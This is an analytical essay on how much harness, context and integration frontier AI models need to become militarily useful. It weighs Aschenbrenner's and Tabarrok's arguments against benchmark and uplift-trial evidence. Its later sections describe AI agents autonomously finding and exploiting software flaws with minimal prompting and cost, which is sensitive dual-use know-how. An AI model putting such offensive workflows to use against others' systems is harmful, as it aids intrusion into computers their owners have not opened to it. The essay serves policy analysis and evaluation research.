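# How much scaffolding advanced AI needs to reach militarily relevant capabilities

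## The question and the argument behind it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable trained networks of its day. It is a large file of numbers that, when run on suitable chips, turns a request into text, computer code or commands to other software. Armed forces and intelligence services want such models, and how tightly a government should control them depends partly on how useful a model is to a military on its own. A nuclear bomb works as delivered, whereas electricity is useful to an army only after engineers have built it into something like a radio, a searchlight or a submarine's motor, which takes further inventions, trained people and a lot of time. Whether a frontier model is more like the bomb or more like electricity depends largely on how much *scaffolding* it needs, meaning everything that somebody has to add to a model's output before a task gets done.

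The question took its current form in the summer of 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over frontier AI research and Maxwell Tabarrok replied that it would not need to.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he adds up three trends. The computing power used for training had roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms had contributed about as much again. He calls the third trend "unhobbling", which means gains from letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or room to reason step by step. If the trends continue to the end of 2027, he finds it plausible that models will do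 the work of an AI researcher. That is his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do essentially any job a person could do remotely. Millions of automated researchers might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, with superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, soon after. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this timetable rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

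In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that a government AGI project will exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He insists that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", although he also calls the project the only sane option. He draws on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility years before officials did, the first government committee achieved little, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be similarly slow at first and then act suddenly. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system breaking into critical infrastructure on its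 own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the laboratories.

He explains how better software could produce a military advantage in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, which compares a lead in superintelligence with the 20 to 30 year technological lead that the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war took only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of tireless scientists and engineers, who could make a century's worth of military advances in less than ten years. He concludes that a lead of one to three years would decide a war, perhaps even against a nuclear-armed opponent, and so places AGI in a category "more like nukes than the internet".

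A government that believed this would want to keep the technology from its rivals, and in *Lock Down the Labs* Aschenbrenner argues that companies cannot do that alone. He worries about the theft of both model weights and algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a model, and anyone who copies them gets the product of all the investment without paying for it. He concedes that the theft of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would have mattered little, but he is concerned about the first models able to automate AI research. The algorithmic secrets are the methods behind the training. He considers them worth as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and a researcher could pass on many of them in a short conversation. He cites an unnamed security expert who thinks China would probably still get the weights if it made them its first priority,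 even after a crash security programme by private companies. He proposes measures used to protect state secrets, namely data centres with no outside connection and the physical protection of a military base, rooms built for classified work, security clearances, and constant monitoring of staff. He wants the same protection for the data centres that run finished models as for those that train them, which would extend the rules well into the commercial business.

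His two other reasons have less to do with spies. He thinks nobody should want a chief executive or a company board to have sole control of such power. Laboratories under commercial pressure may also race through the most dangerous period, when AI systems are improving their successors faster than people can follow. He doubts that regulation could keep up, because decisions would have to be made week by week on ambiguous evidence, as in a war.

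*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could set up and secure such an effort, credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

### Tabarrok's reply

Maxwell Tabarrok's *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024) responded to the essay a month after it came out. He grants the essay's claims that investment, computing power and algorithms will improve by orders of magnitude, that this will be enough for AGI that automates all cognitive jobs, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he denies that a government takeover follows.

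Tabarrok first applies the same premises to electricity. It was very powerful and spread fast, and every tank and missile depends on it, as do the factories that make them. Yet no government ever gathered the electrical engineers at a secret site. Private firms did most of the inventing and still generate most of the power. He says much the same of explosives, steel, computing and the internet, which governments could not fight without but still buy as customers, often not the largest ones. If importance to war were enough to bring about a Manhattan Project, these technologies should have led to several.

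Tabarrok then explains why there were not. A B-2 stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country with both still cannot build one without the particular engineers and blueprints. A government can therefore leave the early stages of production open to anyone and guard a few late ones, which are easier to keep secret and far cheaper to control than a whole industry. Nuclear weapons are the exception because the state oversees so much of their supply chain. Aschenbrenner had written that AGI secrets would deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. Tabarrok answers that a large part of the supply chain for those vehicles is private and open.

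For Tabarrok, the question about bombs and currents depends on "how much extra scaffolding you need on top of the base model computation" to reach a military goal. If AGI is a single oracle and army that carries out any order, he says, Aschenbrenner is right and governments will fight to keep everyone else from having it. If it is "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of production processes that each add their own tools and information, he thinks the state can protect the processes it cares about without restricting general access to AI.

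The argument depends on two claims. The first is that the late stages are necessary, so a rival who has only the model lacks something important. The second is that a state can keep those stages from the rival. Tabarrok thinks both are true, but Aaron Scher questioned the second in a comment on the post.

To support the first point, Tabarrok cites Aschenbrenner himself, who says that models come out of training "hobbled" and that coding-test scores rise several-fold once a model works inside Devin, a software-writing agent. Tabarrok notes that Devin's makers can sell a distinctive product without owning a distinctive model, because they buy the model and add their own process. He sees a defence ministry in the same position. Its secret applications depend on information it already knows how to protect, and a model without that information reveals little.

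Tabarrok treats the need for scaffolding as a lasting feature of the technology, but in *Situational Awareness* the same passages support the opposite conclusion, that much of this need is temporary. Aschenbrenner describes the hobbling as a list of obvious faults that developers are fixing quickly. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents, and he thinks developers will solve this "onboarding problem", partly by letting models take in far more text at once. He expects intermediate models to need a lot of tedious work to fit into an organisation. A model that can do everything a remote worker does would need much less, because the organisation could give it an account and some instructions, as it would a new colleague. He thinks such a model may arrive before firms have finished installing the earlier ones.

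### What the electricity comparison involves

Tabarrok gives electricity one paragraph, but Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, had already examined its military history with AI in mind. They class electricity as a general-purpose technology, which on the usual definition has great scope for continual improvement, spreads into a wide range of uses, and produces its benefits through changes in the technologies around it. Those surrounding changes are scaffolding. When factory owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, they saved very little energy. The large productivity gains came after they removed the shafts and belts and gave each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools.

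Electricity spread through armies and navies in a similar way. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884. Military uses followed one at a time over decades: wireless to coordinate a battle fleet, searchlights against night attacks, diesel-electric drive for submarines, and electric fire control for guns. Together they had a very large effect. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, narrow technologies whose adoption depends more on a force's money, organisation and tactical needs.

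Tabarrok leaves out their finding that the countries that gained most had a strong civilian electrical industry to draw on. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per head until 1930, and its forces never got the full benefit. A technology like electricity can therefore greatly shift the balance of power, even though no single device or secret is responsible.

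### The layers between a model and a military result

"Scaffolding" covers several things, and an invented example helps to separate them. A staff officer has a list of forty sites behind an opponent's lines and wants to know which to strike first.

Suppose the officer has only the *model*, the trained network as its developer supplies it. Typed into a chat window, the request brings back a fluent page on how planners usually rank targets, with air defences near the top. The advice may be sound, but it concerns targets in general. The network contains nothing about what happened at these sites this morning and has no means of finding out. (A *base model*, strictly speaking, is an earlier stage of the same network, after general training on text and before the training that makes it answer requests. In the 2024 exchange the phrase often means, loosely, whatever the data centre puts out before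 anyone adds to it.)

A *harness* is the software that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the request, checks the reply for a command such as a database search, runs the command, returns the result, and repeats until the task is finished. With a harness, the model can look up the sites one after another, calculate distances, detect that two entries describe the same bridge, and correct the list. But no commander would act on the result if the model could search only public maps and old news.

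The ranking still lacks *context*, the information specific to the task. This includes radar tracks and satellite images from the past few hours, the missiles in stock and their ranges, the commander's aim for the week, and the places the force may not attack. Context can greatly change the order. For example, a minor depot moves to the top if a convoy will be parked there tonight. Most of this information is secret, and little of it is useful a month later.

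*Integration* is the work of connecting all this to the force so that the ranked list can start an attack. The system has to run on a secure network and receive the radar tracks automatically. Its list has to reach the software the staff uses to assign aircraft. Officers need enough training to recognise a bad ranking, a lawyer has to review the proposed strikes, and somebody must have the authority to approve them.

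Writers on AI use "scaffolding" in different senses, which makes their claims hard to compare. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness that runs the loop, and a "scaffold" that supplies tools, memory and other services. Aschenbrenner uses "scaffolding" to mean an arrangement of several model calls, in which one drafts a plan, another proposes solutions and a third criticises them. Tabarrok uses it to mean everything between the data centre and the military goal. His sense is the broadest, and it suits the policy question because a government deciding what to guard has to consider all of those layers.

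The boundary between model and scaffolding also moves. Aschenbrenner's list of unhobbling techniques includes tools and harnesses, which sit outside the network, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the network's answers to alter the network itself. Developers keep using training to build into the model what scaffolding used to provide. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent skill of AI agents to training on tasks whose results a program can check, which teaches the model to plan in several steps and to use tools. The model may now do planning that a user in 2024 had to supply with extra software, so an estimate of how much scaffolding a task needs can become outdated. However, training can replace only some of the layers. It cannot supply radar tracks recorded after the model was finished, or appoint the officer who approves a strike.

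### Military relevance and degrees of control

A *militarily relevant capability* is an ability that changes what an armed force or intelligence service can do against an opponent. Finding and exploiting a flaw in an opponent's network qualifies, as does a planning tool that lets a brigade move two days sooner, but faster office work, such as summarising memos, does not. This definition is narrower than some. A paper on AI and international security from OpenAI considers three ways AI affects the power of states: the deterrence and projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its situation and adapt. An AI-driven economic boom would count under the second, and Ding and Dafoe argue that effects on industrial productivity are among the most important that a general-purpose technology has on war. But such growth strengthens an armed force through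 the whole economy, and it would not show how much anyone had to add to a model before it was useful in a fight.

"State control" needs the same care, because it can mean anything from a purchase order to a takeover. Roughly in order of how far the government reaches into the industry:

1. The government is a customer. It buys models, or access to them, much as it buys electricity.
2. It buys the model and builds the rest itself, keeping its own harnesses, context and integration secret.
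3. It restricts what rivals can buy. US export controls on AI chips already do this.
4. It sets rules for the release and use of models, for example by requiring a licence or tests before release, or by limiting who may use certain abilities.
5. It imposes security inside the laboratories, with clearances, guarded data centres and monitored staff, while the owners stay private.
6. It directs the work through contracts or a joint venture. Boeing and Lockheed Martin have a relationship of this kind with the Department of Defense.
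7. It owns the laboratories and employs the researchers.

Tabarrok expects the first two of these to be enough. *Situational Awareness* often invokes the Manhattan Project and allows for outright nationalisation, but Aschenbrenner thinks something like defence contracting or a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and government is more likely, with civilian uses returning to private firms once the dangerous period has passed. His forecast is therefore more flexible than Tabarrok suggests in describing it as the nationalisation of an entire industrial base. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner points out that private companies may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, and that by this standard the AI project he envisions would be unusually private.

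## Measuring what a model and its scaffolding each add

Testers can estimate how much better a model performs with added scaffolding, and how much better the same scaffolding performs with a newer model. They run the same tasks twice, changing only the scaffolding, the model, or whether the person doing the work has AI at all.

### Three comparisons and their formulas

Let P(model, scaffolding) stand for the share of tasks that a model completes with particular scaffolding around it. The comparisons are then simple subtractions:

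- scaffold gain = P(model A, rich scaffolding) − P(model A, plain scaffolding)
- model gain = P(model B, plain scaffolding) − P(model A, plain scaffolding)
- uplift = P(people with AI) − P(people without AI)

Scaffold gain is the measure most relevant to Tabarrok's claim that a rival with only the model lacks something important. But it does not show how hard the missing scaffolding is to build, because even trivial scaffolding can produce a large gain.

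Model gain shows what a rival loses by having an older or weaker model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a test of AI hacking by the defence contractor Booz Allen, measures it. The firm, which has a commercial interest in the subject, had 18 models issue commands one at a time to an attacking computer, with no menu of tools, so that differences in the results came from the models. It then gave an attack harness to Claude Sonnet, which had scored 13 against the leader's 80, and Sonnet rivalled the leader. A ranking of models under a plain harness may therefore not hold under a better one.

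Uplift studies measure the combined effect of the model, its chat window and the user's skill with them. Testers have to assign people at random to work with or without AI, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Even with random assignment, a poor result could come from the model, limited scaffolding, or users who did not know what to ask.

All three formulas subtract one percentage from another. One can also divide the percentages, or compare failures instead of successes, and the choice affects which gain looks largest. Here are three invented cases:

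| Success rate before and after | Percentage points gained | Successes multiplied by | Failures divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 10% | 8 | 5 | 1.09 |
| 40% → 70% | 30 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 90% → 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 10 |

A different row shows the largest improvement in each column. The fivefold rise in successes in the top row matters to an intelligence service that tries to break into thousands of computers and needs only a few, even though 90% of its attempts still fail. The bottom row, where bad answers drop from one in ten to one in a hundred, matters more to a staff officer who has to rely on every answer. Percentage points suit bulk work in which each completed task is worth about the same. Since a low starting figure makes almost any ratio look impressive, it is safest to look at the two raw percentages first.

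### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with human players. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The scaffold gain was 37.2 points, which raised the score by a factor of 1.6. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 37.3 points to 0.1, a factor of 373.

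The harnesses differed in how they handled memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the other, "compaction", replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

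OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled its developers because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but ARC Prize then tested Astra with and without these settings and got an even larger gain.

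ARC Prize's two best scores for Astra come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Its full results, with the cost of each run, allow a comparison at equal settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Scaffold gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
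| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The better harness adds 36 to 80 points, depending on the reasoning setting. Astra did worse on the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none, which is a reason not to rely on any single row. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the better harness beat Astra at its maximum setting in the Standard one by 34 points.

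Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, later explained that the two figures came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra adds 54.9 points, and moving Astra to the better harness adds another 37.2. But this split depends on the order of the steps, so the harness has no single share of the 92 points. Sol gained 25 points from similar settings, though on the public games, which are easier to obtain, so changing the harness first and the model second might well give a different split.

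ARC Prize defends its plain harness by arguing that it treats all developers alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores. The plain-harness score is the right one for comparing models, but the other is better for judging what an opponent could do with Astra.

The result only partly supports Tabarrok's view. Scaffolding made a very large difference, as he would expect, but a state could not keep this kind of scaffolding to itself. Any developer with access to the model can use the features, and a rival who had stolen the weights could probably write something similar without much trouble.

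Astra can also write some of its own scaffolding. ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that lets the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

### GPT-4, Devin and SWE-bench

The 2024 dispute relied on an older scaffold gain. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 solved only about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, and that Devin's scaffold raised this to between 14% and 23%. SWE-bench pairs real bug reports from open-source software projects with automatic tests that check whether a proposed fix works. The *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) from Cognition, Devin's maker, is the source of the lower figure. It reports 13.86% for Devin, against 1.96% for the best earlier system that had worked without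 help. Devin's score was about seven times as high, an increase of only 12 percentage points.

The comparison mixes the effect of scaffolding with other differences. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted that the company had not disclosed which models Devin used, so part of the gain may have come from a better model. According to Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Devin attempted a random quarter of the tasks and had to find the faulty files itself, whereas the models it was compared with were told which files to edit. Slashdot reported that GPT-4 solved 1.74% even with that help. Having to find the files put Devin at a disadvantage, so scaffolding very likely did help a lot, but nobody outside Cognition could say how much.

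A better example is SWE-agent, a scaffold that Princeton researchers released soon afterwards. It gives a model such as GPT-4 an interface built for browsing a project's code. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition* put its score at 12.29%. This confirms the rough size of the gain but weakens the lesson Tabarrok drew from Devin's commercial success, because a free scaffold from a university group did nearly as well.

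In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with 500 tasks that people had checked, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models kept failing, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a solver who had never seen the answers could have scored only around 84%. Some models had seen them, because their training data included tasks and solutions from the benchmark.

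The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed". Epoch also substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A rise in Epoch's results across that date would therefore combine gains from the model with gains from the scaffold, even though the test's name stayed the same.

### Scaffolding measured in training compute

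A gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test is not the same amount of progress as ten points on a programming test. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much training compute would have had the same effect as an enhancement. If a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and the enhancement raises its score to p\*, one estimates C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p\* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

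One of their examples is LATS, a harness in which a model writes several candidate programs, tests them, comments on what went wrong and continues from the most promising one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Common estimates put the training of GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. On this test, at least, the harness therefore improved performance more than the roughly tenfold increase in training computation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

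Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training they needed usually took under 1% of the compute used in the original run. The gains varied widely by task. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, did better on facts and arithmetic than a model trained with 20 times as much compute, but it hardly improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

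The individual numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors may have picked tests that suited their methods. They also suspect diminishing returns, so multiplying the gains from several enhancements would probably overstate their combined effect.

A more basic limit is that compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all. No amount of further training would let a model with no connection to a laboratory robot operate one, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Much of the context and integration that armed forces add to a model enables tasks of this kind. Compute-equivalent gain is therefore a reasonable way to value a harness but of little use for those layers.

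### The token budget

The tenfold figure doesn't account for the extra computation LATS used. LATS generated up to five candidates at each of eight stages and called the model twice for each candidate, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a single answer. GPT-3.5 therefore used far more computation per problem than the GPT-4 it was compared with.

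Repeated tries alone can produce an apparent gain. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and 20 tries, the chance is 64%, even though neither the model nor its scaffolding has improved. A small version of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, outperformed a larger version with 100 times as much training because the small one produced a million candidate programs per problem and the larger one produced only a thousand.

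Generating many answers helps only if someone or something can recognise the right one. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, and a break-in either succeeds or fails. But if a model writes twenty plans for a military operation and only one is good, the staff still have to find it, and that may be most of the work.

A fair comparison therefore gives both sides the same amount of computation, or better still, shows how each score changes as computation increases. Scaffolding sometimes saves tokens. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. So extra computation cannot explain Astra's gain, though it may explain a good part of the gain from LATS. The amount of computation a harness needs also affects where it can be used. An intelligence service can leave a model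 running overnight at a data centre, but a harness that needs 80 times the computation may be useless to a ship's crew with a few computers and ten minutes to decide.

### People with and without AI

Uplift takes the longest to measure, because it requires enough people doing the work to average out their differences. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the ordinary internet and gave the other 77 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not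 know who had used AI. The main outcome was completion of three tasks that together model making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift is minus 1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter roughly as well as they fit AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the work proved much harder than they expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its main result is weak evidence that AI has no effect.

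Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect, but under their model the probability of some benefit is 85.5%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This analysis deserves less weight than a preregistered one because the researchers chose it after seeing the data, but it uses much more of the data from the trial. The most likely interpretation seems to be that AI provides a modest benefit.

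That is a weak result for models that outscore experts on some written biology tests, probably partly because the work takes manual skill, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants also had trouble judging the models' answers. On one task these were often wrong, and a beginner could not easily tell. Using the models more did not help on the one task with enough successes to check.

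A gain from AI can go undetected when people lack something else they need to succeed. Suppose that success requires both knowing what to do and having the manual skill to do it, and that the two are independent. If AI raises the share of people who know what to do from 50% to 90%, but only one person in ten has the skill, the success rate rises from 5% to 9%, and a trial with 153 people would very likely miss the difference. In a laboratory where eight in ten have the skill, the same AI raises the success rate from 40% to 72%. Both increases are by a factor of 1.8. A result for beginners may therefore be weak evidence about a state laboratory with trained staff, although trained staff also know more to begin with, which leaves less for AI to add. Manual skill is also not always the obstacle that experts expect. They had thought it would make one of the tasks hard, but beginners without AI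 did much better at that task than predicted.

Another reason for caution is that participants used models available in mid-2025, mostly through a chat window. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate for models with more scaffolding. Two studies from the research institute RAND show how quickly such a finding can go out of date in hacking, which needs no manual skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people were given hacking exercises, half of them with access to AI models from 2025. The uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without the models.

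Four weeks later RAND published a rerun, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It gave the same exercises to newer Claude models inside Claude Code, a harness that lets a model run commands on a computer. The models solved each exercise in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The rerun changed the model, the harness and the role of the human at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that disappointing results from chatbots are weak evidence about what agents can do.

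### Errors in both directions

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. With too little of it, the score understates the model's ability. An official who saw Sol's 7.8% in July 2026 might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models were bad at learning unfamiliar games, but much of the shortfall came from two settings. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers looking for dangerous abilities use the best enhancements available and treat the resulting score as a lower bound, since someone may later find better scaffolding for the same weights. They also suggest a safety buffer, in which developers take precautions at a lower score than the one they consider dangerous.

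Prepared tests can also overstate what a model can do. Testers need tasks with known answers, so they usually make sure beforehand that an answer exists. When Booz Allen planted a flaw in a small program, models of all kinds scored near the maximum at finding it. Almost all of them scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, and only Claude Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it. Sperisen and colleagues add that the targets in their exercises were passive, whereas a real network may have defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The harness can therefore make a score too low while the task makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

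Outsiders also cannot check military results, because the context and integration that matter most to an armed force are secret. A ministry that measures scaffold gain on its own data cannot release the tasks for anyone else to repeat. Even published scores can change without notice. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered figures, including the model's rate of false statements, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. *Fortune* could catch this because the page was public. If a contractor announces that its classified system has halved the time a staff needs to plan an operation, there is no archived page to consult and usually no independent laboratory with access to the system, so the figure deserves only the limited trust given to any manufacturer's claims about its own product.

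## Computer network attack, in tests and in a real espionage campaign

Breaking into computers has required less scaffolding than any other militarily relevant task. The work consists largely of reading and writing software, which models do well. A model can also get much of the context it lacks by examining the target computer to learn what it runs. Because success is easy to recognise, the model can see what went wrong and try again without a person judging each attempt.

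### A one-paragraph request

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Because the model was skilled at hacking, Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. The testers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated software environment with no internet connection. They then started Claude Code with Mythos as its model and essentially asked it, in one paragraph, to find a security flaw. Mythos read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and produced either a report or a statement that it had found nothing.

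This is very little scaffolding. The harness was an ordinary product for programmers, the context was source code that anyone can download, and there was almost no integration to do. The testers added to this by having the model rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, setting separate copies to work on different files, and passing each report to another copy to check whether the flaw was real and important.

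They also did about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost just under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the total is the better estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. That is still a trivial sum for an intelligence service.

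The user did not need much expertise either. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for a way to take over a remote computer, left it running overnight, and found a complete, working attack program in the morning. This is an anecdote from the model's maker, and it doesn't include how many such attempts failed. However, it is consistent with RAND's finding that newer Claude models in Claude Code could solve hacking exercises from prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge.

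Anthropic did need experts to check the results before it reported them to the software's owners. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89% of them. This slow checking was one reason owners had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the suspected flaws by the time of the announcement. An attacker could skip most of this work because they would not need to report the flaws to anyone.

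### Different models under like conditions

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, its best model of February 2026, to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner does not allow. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. They don't give the exact number of attempts for either model, but if the numbers were similar, Mythos succeeded about 90 times as often.

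A second comparison gave a similar result. The testers ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst failure it could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached grade 5, full control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

Both of these were Anthropic's own tests, so results on benchmarks from outside researchers are better evidence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such benchmarks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, uses 41 known and repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, so it only has to write the exploit, not find the flaw. A program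 scores the result. All models ran in the same harness with a limit of 300 turns, three times with the plain harness and three times with added reminders about the limit.

Mythos reached the highest grade, the ability to run arbitrary code inside V8, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that grade in the standard harness. One other model did so twice, but only with a proprietary scaffold. In the standard harness, Mythos therefore led its nearest rival by 21/41, or 51 percentage points. The proprietary scaffold raised the rival's success rate by at most 2/41, or 5 points.

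The 21 successes overstate what Mythos can do in one attempt, because they count every flaw it exploited at least once in six tries. The comparison with the other models is still fair, since they had six tries as well. The flaws are public, so a model might have relied on what it read about some of them in training. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark, looked closely at a few of the exploits. For one flaw, Mythos had carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on that method, so Mythos probably had not copied it.

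ExploitGym, a larger benchmark from several universities, contains 898 software flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos succeeded on 157 (17.5%) and Opus 4.6 on 15 (1.7%). Both ran in Claude Code, so the difference again comes from the model. Models from other companies ran in the harnesses their developers recommend, which makes comparisons between companies harder to interpret. For the main test, the researchers switched off some of the targets' usual protections, so the rates would be lower against well-defended software.

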